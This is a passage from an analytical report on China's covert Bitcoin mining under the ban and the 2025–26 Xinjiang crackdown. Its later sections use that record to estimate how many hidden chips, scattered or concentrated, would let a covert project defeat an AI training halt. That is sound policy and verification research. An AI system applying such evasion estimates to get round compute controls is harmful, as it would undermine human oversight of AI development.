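The national rules also add at least 0.30 yuan (about 4.7 US cents at 2021 exchange rates) per kilowatt-hour to a miner's electricity price, and the province of Hainan set its surcharge at 0.80 yuan (about 12.5 cents), according to Science and Technology Daily. Neither surcharge would have made an S19 unprofitable in December 2021, when it could break even at 27 cents. In late November 2026, the national surcharge alone was more than an S19 could earn per kilowatt-hour, and it left an 18.5 J/TH machine less than 2 cents to pay for the power itself. But a power company can add the surcharge only for customers already identified as miners.

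The surcharge may do more to deter businesses that host miners. According to Forkast, the NDRC warned that an organisation caught mining could face punitive electricity prices for its future operations. Suppose a factory that uses 10 megawatts lets a miner install another megawatt of S19s. If the surcharge applied to the factory's own power, the factory would pay an extra 26 million yuan or so a year. At December 2021 prices, the mine would have earned about 15 million yuan a year before electricity costs. The threat means little to a hydropower plant because it buys almost no electricity.

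### What do 109,000 addresses amount to?

The best-known national count comes from Qihoo 360, a Chinese cybersecurity company. It detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021, mostly in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong, according to CoinDesk's *China’s Qihoo 360 Built Crypto Mining Monitoring Software to Support Crackdown*. The miners mainly used home broadband, company internet lines and data centres. Qihoo published the figure to promote monitoring software for government agencies and companies, so it had some incentive to report a large number.

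The count can't be reliably converted into hashrate, because one internet address can serve a single computer or a whole mine. If each of the 109,000 addresses had one S19, the total would be 10.4 EH/s. If just 1% of them had 3,000 S19s each, as many as Ben's larger dam site, those alone would have 310 EH/s, more than the whole network at the time. All 30.47 EH/s that Cambridge placed in China that September could have come from about 130 addresses with 2,500 S19s each, so few that missing them all would hardly have changed Qihoo's count.

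Many of the addresses may also have belonged to victims of malware. CNCERT (2021), China's national computer emergency centre, reports that malware controlled computers at nearly 3.19 million Chinese addresses in December 2021, and it names mining as one use of networks of infected computers. It does not count miners, but if about one in thirty of these addresses was mining, they would account for Qihoo's entire count. Guangdong and Jiangsu had the most infections and are also on Qihoo's list, but they have so many people and computers that they would rank high in almost any count.

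*Number of monthly active mining host IPs in China* (Statista, 2022) gives a far larger figure than Qihoo's: 4.7 million active addresses at the end of 2021, from the research firm AskCI Consulting. A monthly count should exceed a daily one like Qihoo's, since home internet addresses change. But even if every address Qihoo found had changed every day, its total for November would have been about 3.3 million. Statista notes that about a fifth of the addresses were outside China, and removing them still leaves 3.8 million. The two counts probably used different definitions of a mining address.

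### The Jiangsu sweep

Jiangsu's regulator published enough figures to give an idea of what kind of machines it had found. The 4,502 addresses had a combined hashrate of just over 10,000 TH/s and used 10.83 megawatts on average. Dividing power by hashrate gives the efficiency:

10,830,000 watts ÷ 10,000 TH/s = 1,083 J/TH

No Bitcoin machine in common use was nearly that inefficient. An S19 needs about 34 J/TH, and even Canaan's 2018 machines needed 109.

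The likely explanation is that most of the electricity went to graphics cards mining other currencies. Each guess took far more electricity with Ethereum's hash function than with Bitcoin's, so ether miners would have added a lot to the power figure and almost nothing to the hashrate. Sparkpool, once the world's largest Ethereum pool, had about 160 TH/s from all its customers, less than the hashrate of two S19s, when it announced its closure in September 2021, according to The Block.

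The 10,000 TH/s must therefore have come almost entirely from specialised machines. If these machines were all mining Bitcoin, 105 S19s could have produced that hash rate using about 340 kilowatts, or 3% of the electricity. Canaan's 2018 machines would have used 10%. The Shanghai list and the graphics cards in the Zhejiang photographs also suggest that these searches mostly caught people mining other currencies.

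The electricity figure is probably an estimate, since a telecom regulator doesn't measure electricity use. It works out at 2.4 kilowatts per address, roughly what two computers full of graphics cards would use. The conclusion doesn't require an exact figure, because the estimate would have to be ten times too high for the average machine to match the efficiency of even Canaan's 2018 model.

Some organizations were not mining deliberately. According to *Jiangsu China Campaigns Against Crypto Mining* (2021), a blog's translation of the notice, hackers were responsible for the mining at the 21% of addresses that belonged to government agencies, universities and companies. English-language press reports gave the percentage but did not mention the hacking. The blog is a weak source, but its account is consistent with what happened in Zhejiang, where malware was also common.

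The authorities in Jiangsu had found miners with a total hashrate of 0.01 EH/s. Cambridge's estimate for China in September was about 3,000 times as large. If the authorities in all 31 provincial-level regions on the mainland had found as much, the total would have been only 1% of that estimate. Ben's smaller dam site alone, with about 2,000 S19s, had 19 times the hashrate found in Jiangsu.

Thousands of suspect addresses in eastern China are therefore poor evidence of how much Bitcoin mining the country had. They are even poorer evidence of how much it has now, because Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. The regulator did not necessarily overlook large Bitcoin mines in Jiangsu, since the province was short of electricity and may have had few of them.

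### Why the national load hides what a substation reveals

National electricity statistics can't reveal the mines that address searches miss. China used roughly 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average load of about 1,180 gigawatts. If Luxor's hashrate figure for mid-2026 is right, covert miners use between 2.1 and 3.5 gigawatts, or 0.2% to 0.3% of that load. National consumption grew by about 5% in 2025, adding as much load every two or three weeks as all the miners use. To detect them in the total, an analyst would have to know consumption without mining to within a fraction of a percent.

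A mine's load is obvious to the staff of the substation or power plant that supplies it. If a substation normally carries 50 megawatts by day and 25 at night, a 20-megawatt mine adds 40% to its daytime load and 80% to its nighttime load. The same mine is less than 0.002% of China's average load. Between about 105 and 175 mines of this size would account for all the power that Luxor's estimate implies, and even their combined load would be too small to notice in national statistics.

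The large closures of 2021 took place where local authorities already knew about the mines or checked the power plants directly. Inner Mongolia closed 45 mining projects in the first nine months of the year, which would in theory save 6.58 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to Science and Technology Daily. Yunnan put the saving from ending illegal power supply by its small and medium-sized hydropower stations at 2 billion kilowatt-hours. The table shows these official estimates as average power, alongside the Jiangsu figures.

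| | What the authorities found | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu, October 2021 | 4,502 internet addresses | 10.8 megawatts |
| Yunnan, by December 2021 | Illegal supply from hydropower stations | 230 megawatts |
| Inner Mongolia, January to September 2021 | 45 mining projects | 750 megawatts |

Inner Mongolia had little need for detective work, since many of its mines had operated openly. It needed only the will to close them.

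Detection worked best in eastern cities such as Suzhou and Nanjing, in Jiangsu province. Miners there used metered electricity and ordinary internet lines, the telecom company could identify the customer, and the government was short of power and wanted to find the miners. A mine at a remote power plant can avoid both the meter and the address search, and the people who know about its load are the ones selling it power. Xinjiang's grid companies and officials could find a large mine from its load, but the methods used in Jiangsu would not force them to report it.

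Science and Technology Daily reported that China had practically eliminated large mines by the end of 2021. But Cambridge's estimate for January 2022 implies that miners in China were still using about 2.4 gigawatts of power. Unless that estimate was far too high, the authorities had either missed some large mines or left more than a hundred smaller ones running.

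## What did the crackdown of December 2025 to 2026 achieve?

In mid-December 2025, people in the mining trade reported that 400,000 machines had shut down in Xinjiang, taking about 100 EH/s off the network. The lasting loss was probably closer to 20 EH/s, about a seventh of what Luxor had estimated China's hashrate to be that autumn. In February 2026 the government issued a new notice barring manufacturers from selling mining machines in China. Chinese hashrate fell again in the first half of the year, but so did hashrate in most other countries, because bitcoin had lost half its value.

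### Six days in December

The shutdowns came two weeks after a meeting in Beijing on 28 November. According to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*, the central bank met officials from 12 other bodies, including the NDRC and the Ministry of Public Security. The meeting was about trading, so it may have had little to do with the mines. Harper's sources blamed the inspections on operators who had promoted their mines on TikTok and Rednote, a Chinese social media app.

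On 13 December, Jack Kong, a former co-chair of Canaan who now runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, posted on X that miners in Xinjiang were under renewed scrutiny. He then posted that the network had lost about 100 EH/s, or 8%, in a day and that at least 400,000 machines in China had shut down. TheEnergyMag dates the second post to 15 December and Harper dates it to the 14th, perhaps because of the time difference between Beijing and the United States.

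Harper's article appeared on Monday the 15th. An anonymous source confirmed that about 100 EH/s was going offline, described an "extended inspection phase initiated by the central government", and said many miners had switched off voluntarily. Kevin Zhang, formerly of Foundry, thought as many as 500,000 machines might be affected. Harper later added that a cold snap had raised power prices in the United States and that miners there were also cutting back.

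A one-day fall of 8% means little if Kong calculated it from the number of blocks, because luck typically changes that number by about 12% from one day to the next. Harper's seven-day average is steadier. It fell by 5.6%, from 1,125 to 1,062 EH/s, between 12 and 15 December. Luck typically changes such an average by about 3% over three days, so some machines had probably gone offline, but it's impossible to tell from the average how many or in which country.

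### Do 400,000 machines make 100 EH/s?

Kong's figures of 100 EH/s and 400,000 machines imply an average of 250 TH/s per machine. Harper estimated their power draw at 1.3 to 1.63 gigawatts, using the much older Antminer S19 as a baseline. A standard S19 runs at 95 TH/s and draws 3.25 kilowatts, so 400,000 of them would use 1.3 gigawatts but produce only 38 EH/s. Producing 100 EH/s would take about 1.05 million S19s, drawing 3.4 gigawatts.

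The power estimate also adds no independent evidence. Its lower end is Kong's 400,000 machines multiplied by 3.25 kilowatts, and its upper end matches Zhang's 500,000 multiplied by the same number. Zhang's own estimate of 2 gigawatts includes cooling and other equipment at the sites. If the machine counts are wrong, all these power figures are too.

Kong's claim could still be true. Philpot describes machines that need 14 to 17 J/TH as modern, and 100 EH/s of those would draw 1.4 to 1.7 gigawatts, close to Harper's range. But nearly every machine that went offline would have to be that new, and miners in the region also had S19 XPs, a 2022 model that runs at 140 TH/s. If all 400,000 machines were S19 XPs, they would produce only 56 EH/s. If half were, the other half would have to average 360 TH/s to bring the total to 100 EH/s, and only large water-cooled models can run that fast.

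| If 400,000 machines shut down and each was | Hashrate lost | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A standard S19 (95 TH/s) | 38 EH/s | 1.3 gigawatts |
| An S19 XP (140 TH/s) | 56 EH/s | about 1.2 gigawatts |
| A modern machine (250 TH/s at 14–17 J/TH) | 100 EH/s | 1.4–1.7 gigawatts |

Kong may have calculated the 400,000 figure from the fall in the whole network's hashrate, assuming that it had all happened in China. Dividing 100 EH/s by 250 TH/s, a plausible round number for a new machine's hashrate, gives exactly 400,000. Harper's anonymous source gives the claim some support, but the trade is small and the post was already circulating, so the source may have been repeating the same number.

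### What happened at the mining pools

Pools' own figures are much less noisy than estimates from blocks. TheEnergyMag compared the hashrate that large pools reported before, during and after the dip. The steepest falls on Monday were at pools with mostly North American customers. Foundry lost about 180 EH/s within hours, and Foundry and Luxor's pool together lost about 200 EH/s. This is consistent with American miners reducing their power use during the cold.

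Five pools with Chinese origins (Antpool, F2Pool, ViaBTC, SpiderPool and Binance Pool) lost about 100 EH/s between them. Kong gave the same figure for the fall in the whole network, but the pool figures add up to a momentary fall of about 300 EH/s, a third of it from these five. Some of the five pools' customers were outside China. ViaBTC has many Russian miners, and some of Bitmain's American operations connect to Antpool.

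Most of the hashrate soon came back. By Wednesday the 17th, the pools' combined total was only about 20 EH/s below its level before the dip. By Thursday, Foundry and Luxor were above their readings from the 14th, Antpool and F2Pool were down by a few EH/s, and SpiderPool was still down by about 20 EH/s. TheEnergyMag concluded that SpiderPool probably had an unusually large number of customers in Xinjiang and that the disruption there was in the low tens of EH/s.

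A fall in one pool's hashrate is weak evidence of a shutdown by itself, because miners can switch pools without turning off their machines. CFi.CN's *币安比特币矿池一周仅挖出一个区块 即将停止运营* (2026) makes this point about Binance Pool, which shrank from about 26 EH/s in December 2025 to 9.2 EH/s in October 2026, shortly before it closed. SpiderPool's missing customers could also have switched pools. On the 17th the shortfall across all the pools was also about 20 EH/s, which suggests the machines were off, but by the 18th the American pools had grown enough to hide a transfer of several EH/s.

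The recovery is also consistent with a much larger shutdown that lasted only a few days. TheEnergyMag thought it plausible that miners in Xinjiang had switched off over the weekend to avoid inspectors and then quietly restarted. A miner who stops for three days loses less than 1% of a year's income, which is a small loss compared with losing the machines. If every machine that went offline at the Chinese-origin pools was in Xinjiang, the shutdown there briefly reached 100 EH/s, and about four fifths of that hashrate was back by Thursday. The timing of the recovery doesn't show whether this happened, because American miners were coming back online during the same days.

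Kong and Harper's source may therefore have been roughly right about the peak, but was wrong if they meant that 100 EH/s would stay offline. The source had said that miners might sell their S19 XPs and newer water-cooled machines if they saw little chance of restarting, but most of those who stopped evidently thought they could restart.

Miners of other currencies may have suffered more. Litecoin's hashrate fell on the same Monday from 3.38 to 2.65 petahashes per second, or 22%, and had barely recovered by Thursday. Litecoin uses a different hash function and different machines from Bitcoin. Bitmain's L7, a common model, runs at about 9.5 gigahashes per second and draws 3.4 kilowatts, so the fall is equivalent to about 77,000 L7s using 260 megawatts. Some of the machines that people in Xinjiang saw go offline may never have contributed to Bitcoin's hashrate.

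### How much stayed offline?

Luxor cut its estimate for China from 145 EH/s in October 2025 to 125 EH/s in January 2026, and Philpot attributes the fall to the crackdown. The 20 EH/s drop equals SpiderPool's shortfall, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because Luxor's figures for China move in steps of five and the pool analysis was already public when Luxor lowered its estimate.

Philpot also repeats the claim that about 400,000 machines went offline. If they had all stayed off and accounted for the whole cut in hashrate, they would have averaged only 50 TH/s each, about half the hashrate of an S19. Either the count is too high, or most of the machines were running again by January.

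The true loss could be somewhat larger than 20 EH/s, because Luxor's October figure predates the shutdowns by two months. Hashrate in the rest of the world grew by 6% between the October and January updates. If China's hashrate would otherwise have grown at the same rate, it would have reached 154 EH/s by January, making the loss 29 EH/s. These two estimates imply that between 14% and 19% of China's hashrate was still missing a few weeks after the inspections.

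For machines that use 18.5 to 30 J/TH, a loss of 20 EH/s corresponds to 370 to 600 megawatts, or about 18 to 30 mines of 20 megawatts each. That is a lot of power for inspectors to take offline in a few weeks, but the loss cancelled only about half a year of growth. It returned China's hashrate to the 125 EH/s that Luxor had estimated for the third quarter of 2025, which was still 14% above the first estimate from early that year.

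### The notice of 6 February 2026

On 6 February 2026 the central bank, the NDRC and six other authorities issued a notice on virtual currencies (Yinfa [2026] No. 42). The State Council had consented to the notice, which took effect at once. According to Caixin's *China Reinforces Crypto Ban, Maps Rules for Real-World-Asset Tokens* (2026), it followed a surge of market discussion about virtual assets in the second half of 2025. Most of the notice concerns trading, stablecoins (virtual currencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) and tokens that represent assets such as property or debt.

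The notice repealed the central bank's September 2021 circular on trading. It did not repeal the NDRC's separate mining notice from the same month, the source of the mining ban, as Reed Smith's *China’s new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation* points out. Under the ninth clause, provincial governments must follow the NDRC's 2021 mining rules. In the English text in MEXC's *Multiple ministries issued a notice on further preventing and handling risks* (2026), each province is "fully responsible" for regulating mining in its area. Provinces must find and close existing mines, prevent new ones, and stop manufacturers from providing "mining machine sales and other services" within China.

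Lawyers saw less change in the notice's mining rules than at least one news report did. The article published by Tiger Brokers lists mining among four areas in which the notice strengthened the 2021 policy. *Key Takeaways from Notice No.42* (Liao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the closure of existing mines and the ban on new ones as continuing rules, and includes nothing about mining among the important changes. *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns* (Xie, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes the notice as the start of another crackdown but leaves mining out of its summary.

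For existing mines, the lawyers' reading is the better one. Provinces already had overall responsibility under the 2021 mining notice. The new clause sets no deadline for closing mines and no penalty for provinces where they stay open. It also doesn't change Xinjiang's surplus electricity or its government's reasons to tolerate quiet operators.

The new ban on domestic sales might have done more than the inspections if it had been in force and effective in 2025. According to Luxor's figures, China added 35 EH/s between early 2025 and October, well above the 20 EH/s it lost in December. Regulators would also have only a few manufacturers to supervise and, unlike the mines, these are large companies with public accounts.

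However, the clause names only manufacturers, not brokers or miners who resell used machines, although a court could still declare such a sale void. A Chinese company could also buy machines through a foreign distributor and bring them back into China. A sales ban doesn't stop the machines already running there. It works slowly, by preventing miners from replacing machines that break or become too inefficient to cover their electricity costs.

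Demand for new machines has been low everywhere in 2026, so sales figures can't yet show whether the ban works. Better evidence that it does would be Canaan and its rivals selling many machines abroad but almost none in China during a period of high prices.

### Enforcement since February

The notice was still in force in June, according to CryptoSlate's *China PBOC Virtual Currency and RWA Notice No. 42* (2026), which classes it as agency guidance rather than a statute. By early December 2026, neither the central government nor any province seems to have announced a mine closure under it. In 2021, Inner Mongolia and Yunnan announced how many mines they had closed or how much electricity they had saved.

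The authorities did pursue other virtual currency cases. 每经网's *涉案金额超3亿元！首例区块链虚拟货币新型协助传销案被查处* (2026) describes one in Beijing, where promoters had sold more than 300 million yuan of virtual currency through a pyramid scheme. Police detained the suspected organisers. Regulators fined a technology company that had maintained the system and confiscated income from it, about 930,000 yuan in total, because the company knew or should have known what its customer was doing.

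The same reasoning could apply to a power company with a 20-megawatt customer that runs day and night. The 2021 mining notice already forbids supplying miners, and a few public penalties would give other power producers a reason to refuse them. But no such case seems to have become public since February.

The lack of news about further inspections is only weak evidence that none took place. Information about the December inspections came from people in the trade, not official announcements, and a provincial government gains little by publicising large mines that it was supposed to have closed four years earlier. Inspectors could have continued through 2026 without outsiders hearing about it. If they did, the effect should appear in China's hashrate.

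### Price or policy?

Philpot wrote in the third-quarter update that enforcement in Xinjiang "continues to bleed underground capacity". China's hashrate fell from 125 EH/s in January to 115 EH/s in June. But the same update attributes the worldwide decline to low mining income and calls the pattern a "margin-driven washout rather than a policy story".

Mining income fell sharply as Bitcoin dropped from about $126,000 in October 2025 to the low $60,000s by mid-2026. In February 2026, 1,000 TH/s of computing power earned a record low of $27.89 a day. Luxor estimated in its second-quarter update that 252 EH/s of older machines were idle worldwide.

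Other countries provide a comparison because their miners faced the same bitcoin price without the inspections in Xinjiang. The table uses Luxor's estimates from Philpot's quarterly updates. The first column of changes covers the December shutdowns, and the second covers the months after them.

| | Q4 2025 (EH/s) | Q1 2026 (EH/s) | Q3 2026 (EH/s) | Change, Q4 to Q1 | Change, Q1 to Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
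| China | 145 | 125 | 115 | −14% | −8% |
| United States | 389 | 400 | 345 | +3% | −14% |
| Russia | 160 | 175 | 162 | +9% | −7% |
| Paraguay | 40 | 43 | 44 | +8% | +2% |
| Oman | 30 | 32 | 26 | +7% | −19% |
| Canada | 30 | 28 | 24 | −7% | −14% |
| World except China | 885 | 941 | 825 | +6% | −12% |

Between October and January, China lost 14% of its hashrate while the rest of the world gained 6%. A worldwide fall in mining income can't explain that difference, so enforcement is the likely cause. From January to June, China lost 8% and the rest of the world lost 12%, which raised China's share of world hashrate from 11.7% to 12.2%. If China's hashrate had fallen at the same rate as the rest of the world's, it would have been about 110 EH/s in June, which is lower than Luxor's estimate, so further enforcement isn't needed to explain the fall.

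Luxor could still be right that enforcement continued to reduce capacity, because the average of all other countries may be the wrong comparison. Places with cheap power should lose less capacity when mining income falls. Paraguay's miners, who use cheap hydropower, added 2%. If China's capacity would also have grown by 2% without any inspections, it would have had 128 EH/s in June, which means continued enforcement removed 13 EH/s. If Russia's 7% loss is the better comparison, enforcement removed less than 1 EH/s.

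Electricity prices in Xinjiang would help to decide between these cases. At February's record low, an S19 could still break even with power at 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour. A miner paying 3 cents could run at a profit, but each S19 earned only about 31 cents a day after electricity. That gave miners little reason to risk a raid, especially by restarting a mine that inspectors had just visited. Some of the machines that stopped in December may have stayed off for this reason, in which case enforcement and the low price both contributed to the loss. The same inspections at October's bitcoin price might have had a much shorter effect.

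The annual figures add little to the case for continuing enforcement because they include the loss in December. Philpot notes that China's hashrate was 8% lower in June 2026 than a year earlier, and that China was the only one of the three largest mining countries with a decline. In the second-quarter update, Philpot also suggests that operators had responded to the inspections with "relocation rather than exit". Relocation is plausible, but Luxor publishes no regional breakdown for China, and new machines at untouched sites would have the same effect on the national total as machines moved from Xinjiang.

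The network's recovery in the second half of 2026 is a better test. ChinaTechNews.com's *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) puts world hashrate at about 868 EH/s in late July, probably measured over a short period, since monthly averages were higher. By late October, the 30-day average was close to 1,100 EH/s, according to EconoTimes. FintecDaily's *美国比特币矿企大撤退* (2026) reports that hashrate did not fall when the price of bitcoin then dropped back to about $60,000, well below JPMorgan's $86,000 estimate of the average cost of producing one.

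Miners who had stopped only because of low income could restart during this recovery, while those who feared inspectors would have stayed offline. If low income was the main cause of China's losses after January, the country should have kept its share of about 12%, or around 135 EH/s, in late October. If enforcement was still holding miners back and China remained at 115 EH/s, its share would have fallen to about 10.5%. Luxor's June estimate is too early to distinguish between these explanations.

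## How much leakage would defeat a halt on AI training?

Whether the crackdown left China with 10.5% or 12% of world hashrate makes little difference to the ban's aims. The NDRC wanted to reduce electricity use and carbon emissions. Each mine that closes helps a little, whatever other miners do, so a ban that ended nine tenths of mining would achieve most of its aims.

A compute halt is an order or agreement to stop AI training above a set size, usually because its supporters think larger models would be dangerous. A single forbidden model could defeat it. If 5% of China's AI chips escape control and one project has them all, it may be able to train that model even if the owners of the other 95% obey. But if 800 companies each keep 500 chips to run chatbots, 20% of the country's chips could escape control without any company getting near the limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*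 (2026), a catalogue of 28 ways to check such an agreement, treats covert projects separately from organisations that declare their work.

### Chips, speed and time

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A hidden project defeats the halt if

hidden chips × useful speed per chip × time ≥ training threshold

The research institute Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a data centre in Inner Mongolia, equates 81,000 H100e with 1.60 × 10²⁰ operations (FLOP) per second, or just under 2 × 10¹⁵ per H100e. Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* assumes that they average 30% of their full speed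 and that a large run takes about 100 days. At 30% of full speed, one H100e contributes 5.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.

China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 of them, roughly a third, were smuggled, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gets a total of 1.8 million by adding 460,000 H100e bought legally, 452,000 smuggled and 904,000 made in China. The two totals are not independent, because ChinaTalk took many of its sales figures from Epoch AI and both based their smuggling estimates on the same earlier model. ChinaTalk separately counts about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, which inspectors would have to look for in other countries.

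The stock has grown since then. Horinger's alone grew from 19,000 to 81,000 H100e between March and August 2026. Nobody knows the new total well, partly because shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to China were still "highly uncertain" in August, according to the market research company TrendForce (2026). The calculations here assume 2 million H100e. If the true figure is twice that, each time in the next table would be half as long.

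Governments have not agreed on a threshold, so the table uses three:

- GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is the largest training run known to Epoch AI.
- A run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate companies would reach this size around the end of 2026.

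| Share of China's AI chips in one hidden project | Chips (H100e) | Time to reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | 4 days | 97 days | 2.7 years |
| 10% | 200,000 | 2 days | 49 days | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 400,000 | 1 day | 24 days | 8 months |

With 5% of China's chips, one project could repeat the largest known training run in about three months. If the halt is meant to stop anything bigger than GPT-4, any of these leakage rates would defeat it within a week. If models become dangerous only at ten times the size of Grok 4, a six-month halt would work even with 20% leakage.

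The same formula gives the smallest leakage that would defeat a halt of a given length, assuming one project has all the hidden chips and trains on them throughout.

| Training threshold | 100-day halt | One-year halt | Three-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.2% (3,900 H100e) | 0.05% (1,070 H100e) | 0.02% (360 H100e) |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.9% (97,000 H100e) | 1.3% (27,000 H100e) | 0.4% (8,900 H100e) |
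| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 49% (970,000 H100e) | 13% (270,000 H100e) | 4.5% (89,000 H100e) |

The leakage needed to defeat a halt ranges from one chip in 5,000 to half of all the chips in China, depending on the threshold. A rule about which data centres to inspect therefore has to fit that threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives the example of starting with sites above 100,000 H100e, then moving to those above 10,000 over the next 30 days. A site just under 10,000 H100e would need 2.7 years to match Grok 4, but 39 days to match GPT-4.

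The same leakage rate would hide more compute in a country that has more of it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. A 5% leak in the United States would hide about 720,000 H100e, enough to reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in four and a half months.

### What the formula leaves out

Chips rarely perform as well as their specifications suggest, and how well Huawei's perform is an open question, according to ChinaTalk. The speed used here is also for 8-bit arithmetic, so training with more precise 16-bit numbers would take about twice as long.

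Developing a model takes compute for experiments as well as for the final training run. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A hidden project that had to develop its methods from scratch could need several times the chips in the table. One that took over an existing company's staff and methods would need far fewer extra chips. It also wouldn't have to serve customers, which took up about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

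A three-year training run could make sense during a halt that also stopped chip production and research. Companies normally avoid very long runs because better chips and methods would let them start later and finish sooner. Such a halt would weaken that reason, and a project with few chips would have no faster option.

Time can also help a hidden project in other ways. If researchers halve the compute needed for a given ability, the models allowed under a fixed threshold can be more dangerous, and a hidden project needs only half as many chips to train the model the halt was meant to prevent. If factories keep making chips, the hidden stock can grow, just as Chinese miners kept adding newer machines after the ban. Most of the new chips would probably come from inside China, since TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of the country's market for high-end AI chips in 2026.

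### Why scattered chips are worth less

Each mining machine makes its guesses independently and needs almost no bandwidth. If one breaks down, the others keep running. Splitting a mine of 6,000 machines among ten sites does not change its total hashrate.

In AI training, each chip processes part of a batch of data and works out a small adjustment to the model, then the chips combine their adjustments before going on. They have to update one another several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. In the usual arrangement, no chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so a single slow or broken chip holds up the rest. *Agora* (2026) notes that the training of Meta's largest Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Large runs therefore depend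 on very fast connections, nearly identical chips and an operator who can replace faulty parts quickly. A covert project with smuggled chips would struggle to replace faulty parts quickly, since Nvidia would not service the chips.

For these reasons companies have traditionally trained each large model in a single data centre, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes as easy to detect. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee must have more than a million H100e, since Horinger, one of China's largest data centres, has only 7% as much capacity.

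Research from 2025 and 2026, including *Covenant-72B* (2026) and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), suggests that scattering chips across many sites, which once made training impractical, now multiplies the compute needed by a moderate factor, very roughly 1.5 for eight sites and 6 for 10,000.

The formula divides the chips' useful speed by that multiple. If the multiple is 6, 20% of China's chips would do the work of 3.3% in one place, and would take 146 days instead of 24 to match Grok 4. If it is 1.5, they would do the work of 13% and take 37 days. Scattering the chips would therefore protect a short halt much better than a long one.

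### How large are hidden mines by this measure?

Horinger's computing equipment uses 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. At that rate, the 100,000 H100e in the 5% case would need 210 megawatts, and they could repeat Grok 4's training in about three months. If Luxor's hashrate figure is right, covert miners probably use between 2.1 and 3.5 gigawatts, which is at least ten times as much.

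A single site is less alarming. The larger of Ben's two dam sites in Sichuan had 12 megawatts, enough to run about 5,700 H100e. That hardware could match GPT-4's training compute in 68 days but would need 4.7 years to match Grok 4's. To get 210 megawatts, a project would have to combine about 18 such sites and accept the penalty for spreading training across them, or find a much larger site.

Converting a mine would mean replacing every machine with AI chips, which cost far more. Horinger cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100e. Epoch AI's figures for New Carlisle, a newer American site, imply $50,000 per H100e. A site with 100,000 H100e would therefore cost between $5 billion and $8 billion. For mining, Epoch AI uses a company's figure of $30 million for each new EH/s, including the buildings. At that price, China's 115 EH/s would cost about $3.5 billion, and covert miners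 surely paid less for their older machines. One hidden project able to repeat Grok 4's training in about three months would require more capital than all the covert mining in China.

### Does mining overstate or understate the danger?

The amount of covert mining in China probably overstates how much AI training private owners could continue during a halt without the government's help. Thousands of people could mine covertly without knowing or trusting one another, because each site earned money from its first day. A hidden training project earns nothing until the model works. It also needs specialists, and it can't publicly recruit strangers to contribute chips without revealing itself.

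In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest AI training runs spread over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4. It thought much larger runs were technically feasible and that assembling enough chips was the harder problem. It cited Bitcoin, whose scattered owners had built a network worth about $30 billion, as a sign of how large such projects could grow. But Bitcoin pays its contributors automatically and in public, which a secret project could not do.

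A government would have much less trouble assembling chips. It could take them from companies that already own them, put them in a few large buildings and order the staff to keep quiet. It could also run the project at a loss. Covert miners stop when power costs more than their machines earn, but a state that expected a military or economic advantage from a forbidden model might pay almost any electricity bill.

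*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state with enough chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000 each. One such cluster could match the compute used to train GPT-4 in 78 days. Twenty would equal the 5% case, ignoring any efficiency lost by splitting the chips across sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that a site of 100,000 H100e would be difficult to hide, but that outsiders could not rule one out with full confidence. It estimates that about a million chips worldwide may be impossible to trace to an owner, which sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. If each were equal to an H100, together they could reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in about 97 days, though no single project is likely to have them all.

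The mining estimates, which put 8% to 17% of world hashrate in China in mid-2026, are almost no guide to how well a training project could hide if Beijing itself were protecting it. They measure the mining that survived while the central government wanted it to end and local officials and power companies had reasons to let it continue. With a protected training project, Beijing's telecom regulators and inspectors would be helping to hide it.

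The mine in Fuzhou is the closest parallel to a covert training project, although it dates from before the ban. The equipment that Genesis Mining later tried to recover would have drawn around 190 megawatts with all of it running, slightly more than Horinger's computing equipment uses now. With Horinger's chips, a project could match Grok 4 in four months. Xiao Yi protected a site of that size while deceiving his superiors, but officials sheltering a project for Beijing would not have to deceive theirs.

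## Which ways of checking a halt does the mining record support?

The mining record most supports tracking AI chips from the factory onwards and using inspectors who don't depend on local officials. It least supports relying on reports from the people under inspection. Electricity records and network traffic helped the Chinese authorities find some miners, but both would reveal less about AI training than about mining. Mining is a weak test of supply control because sales of mining machines stayed legal in China until 2026, and the smuggling of AI chips into China is a better test.

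### What the proposals would check

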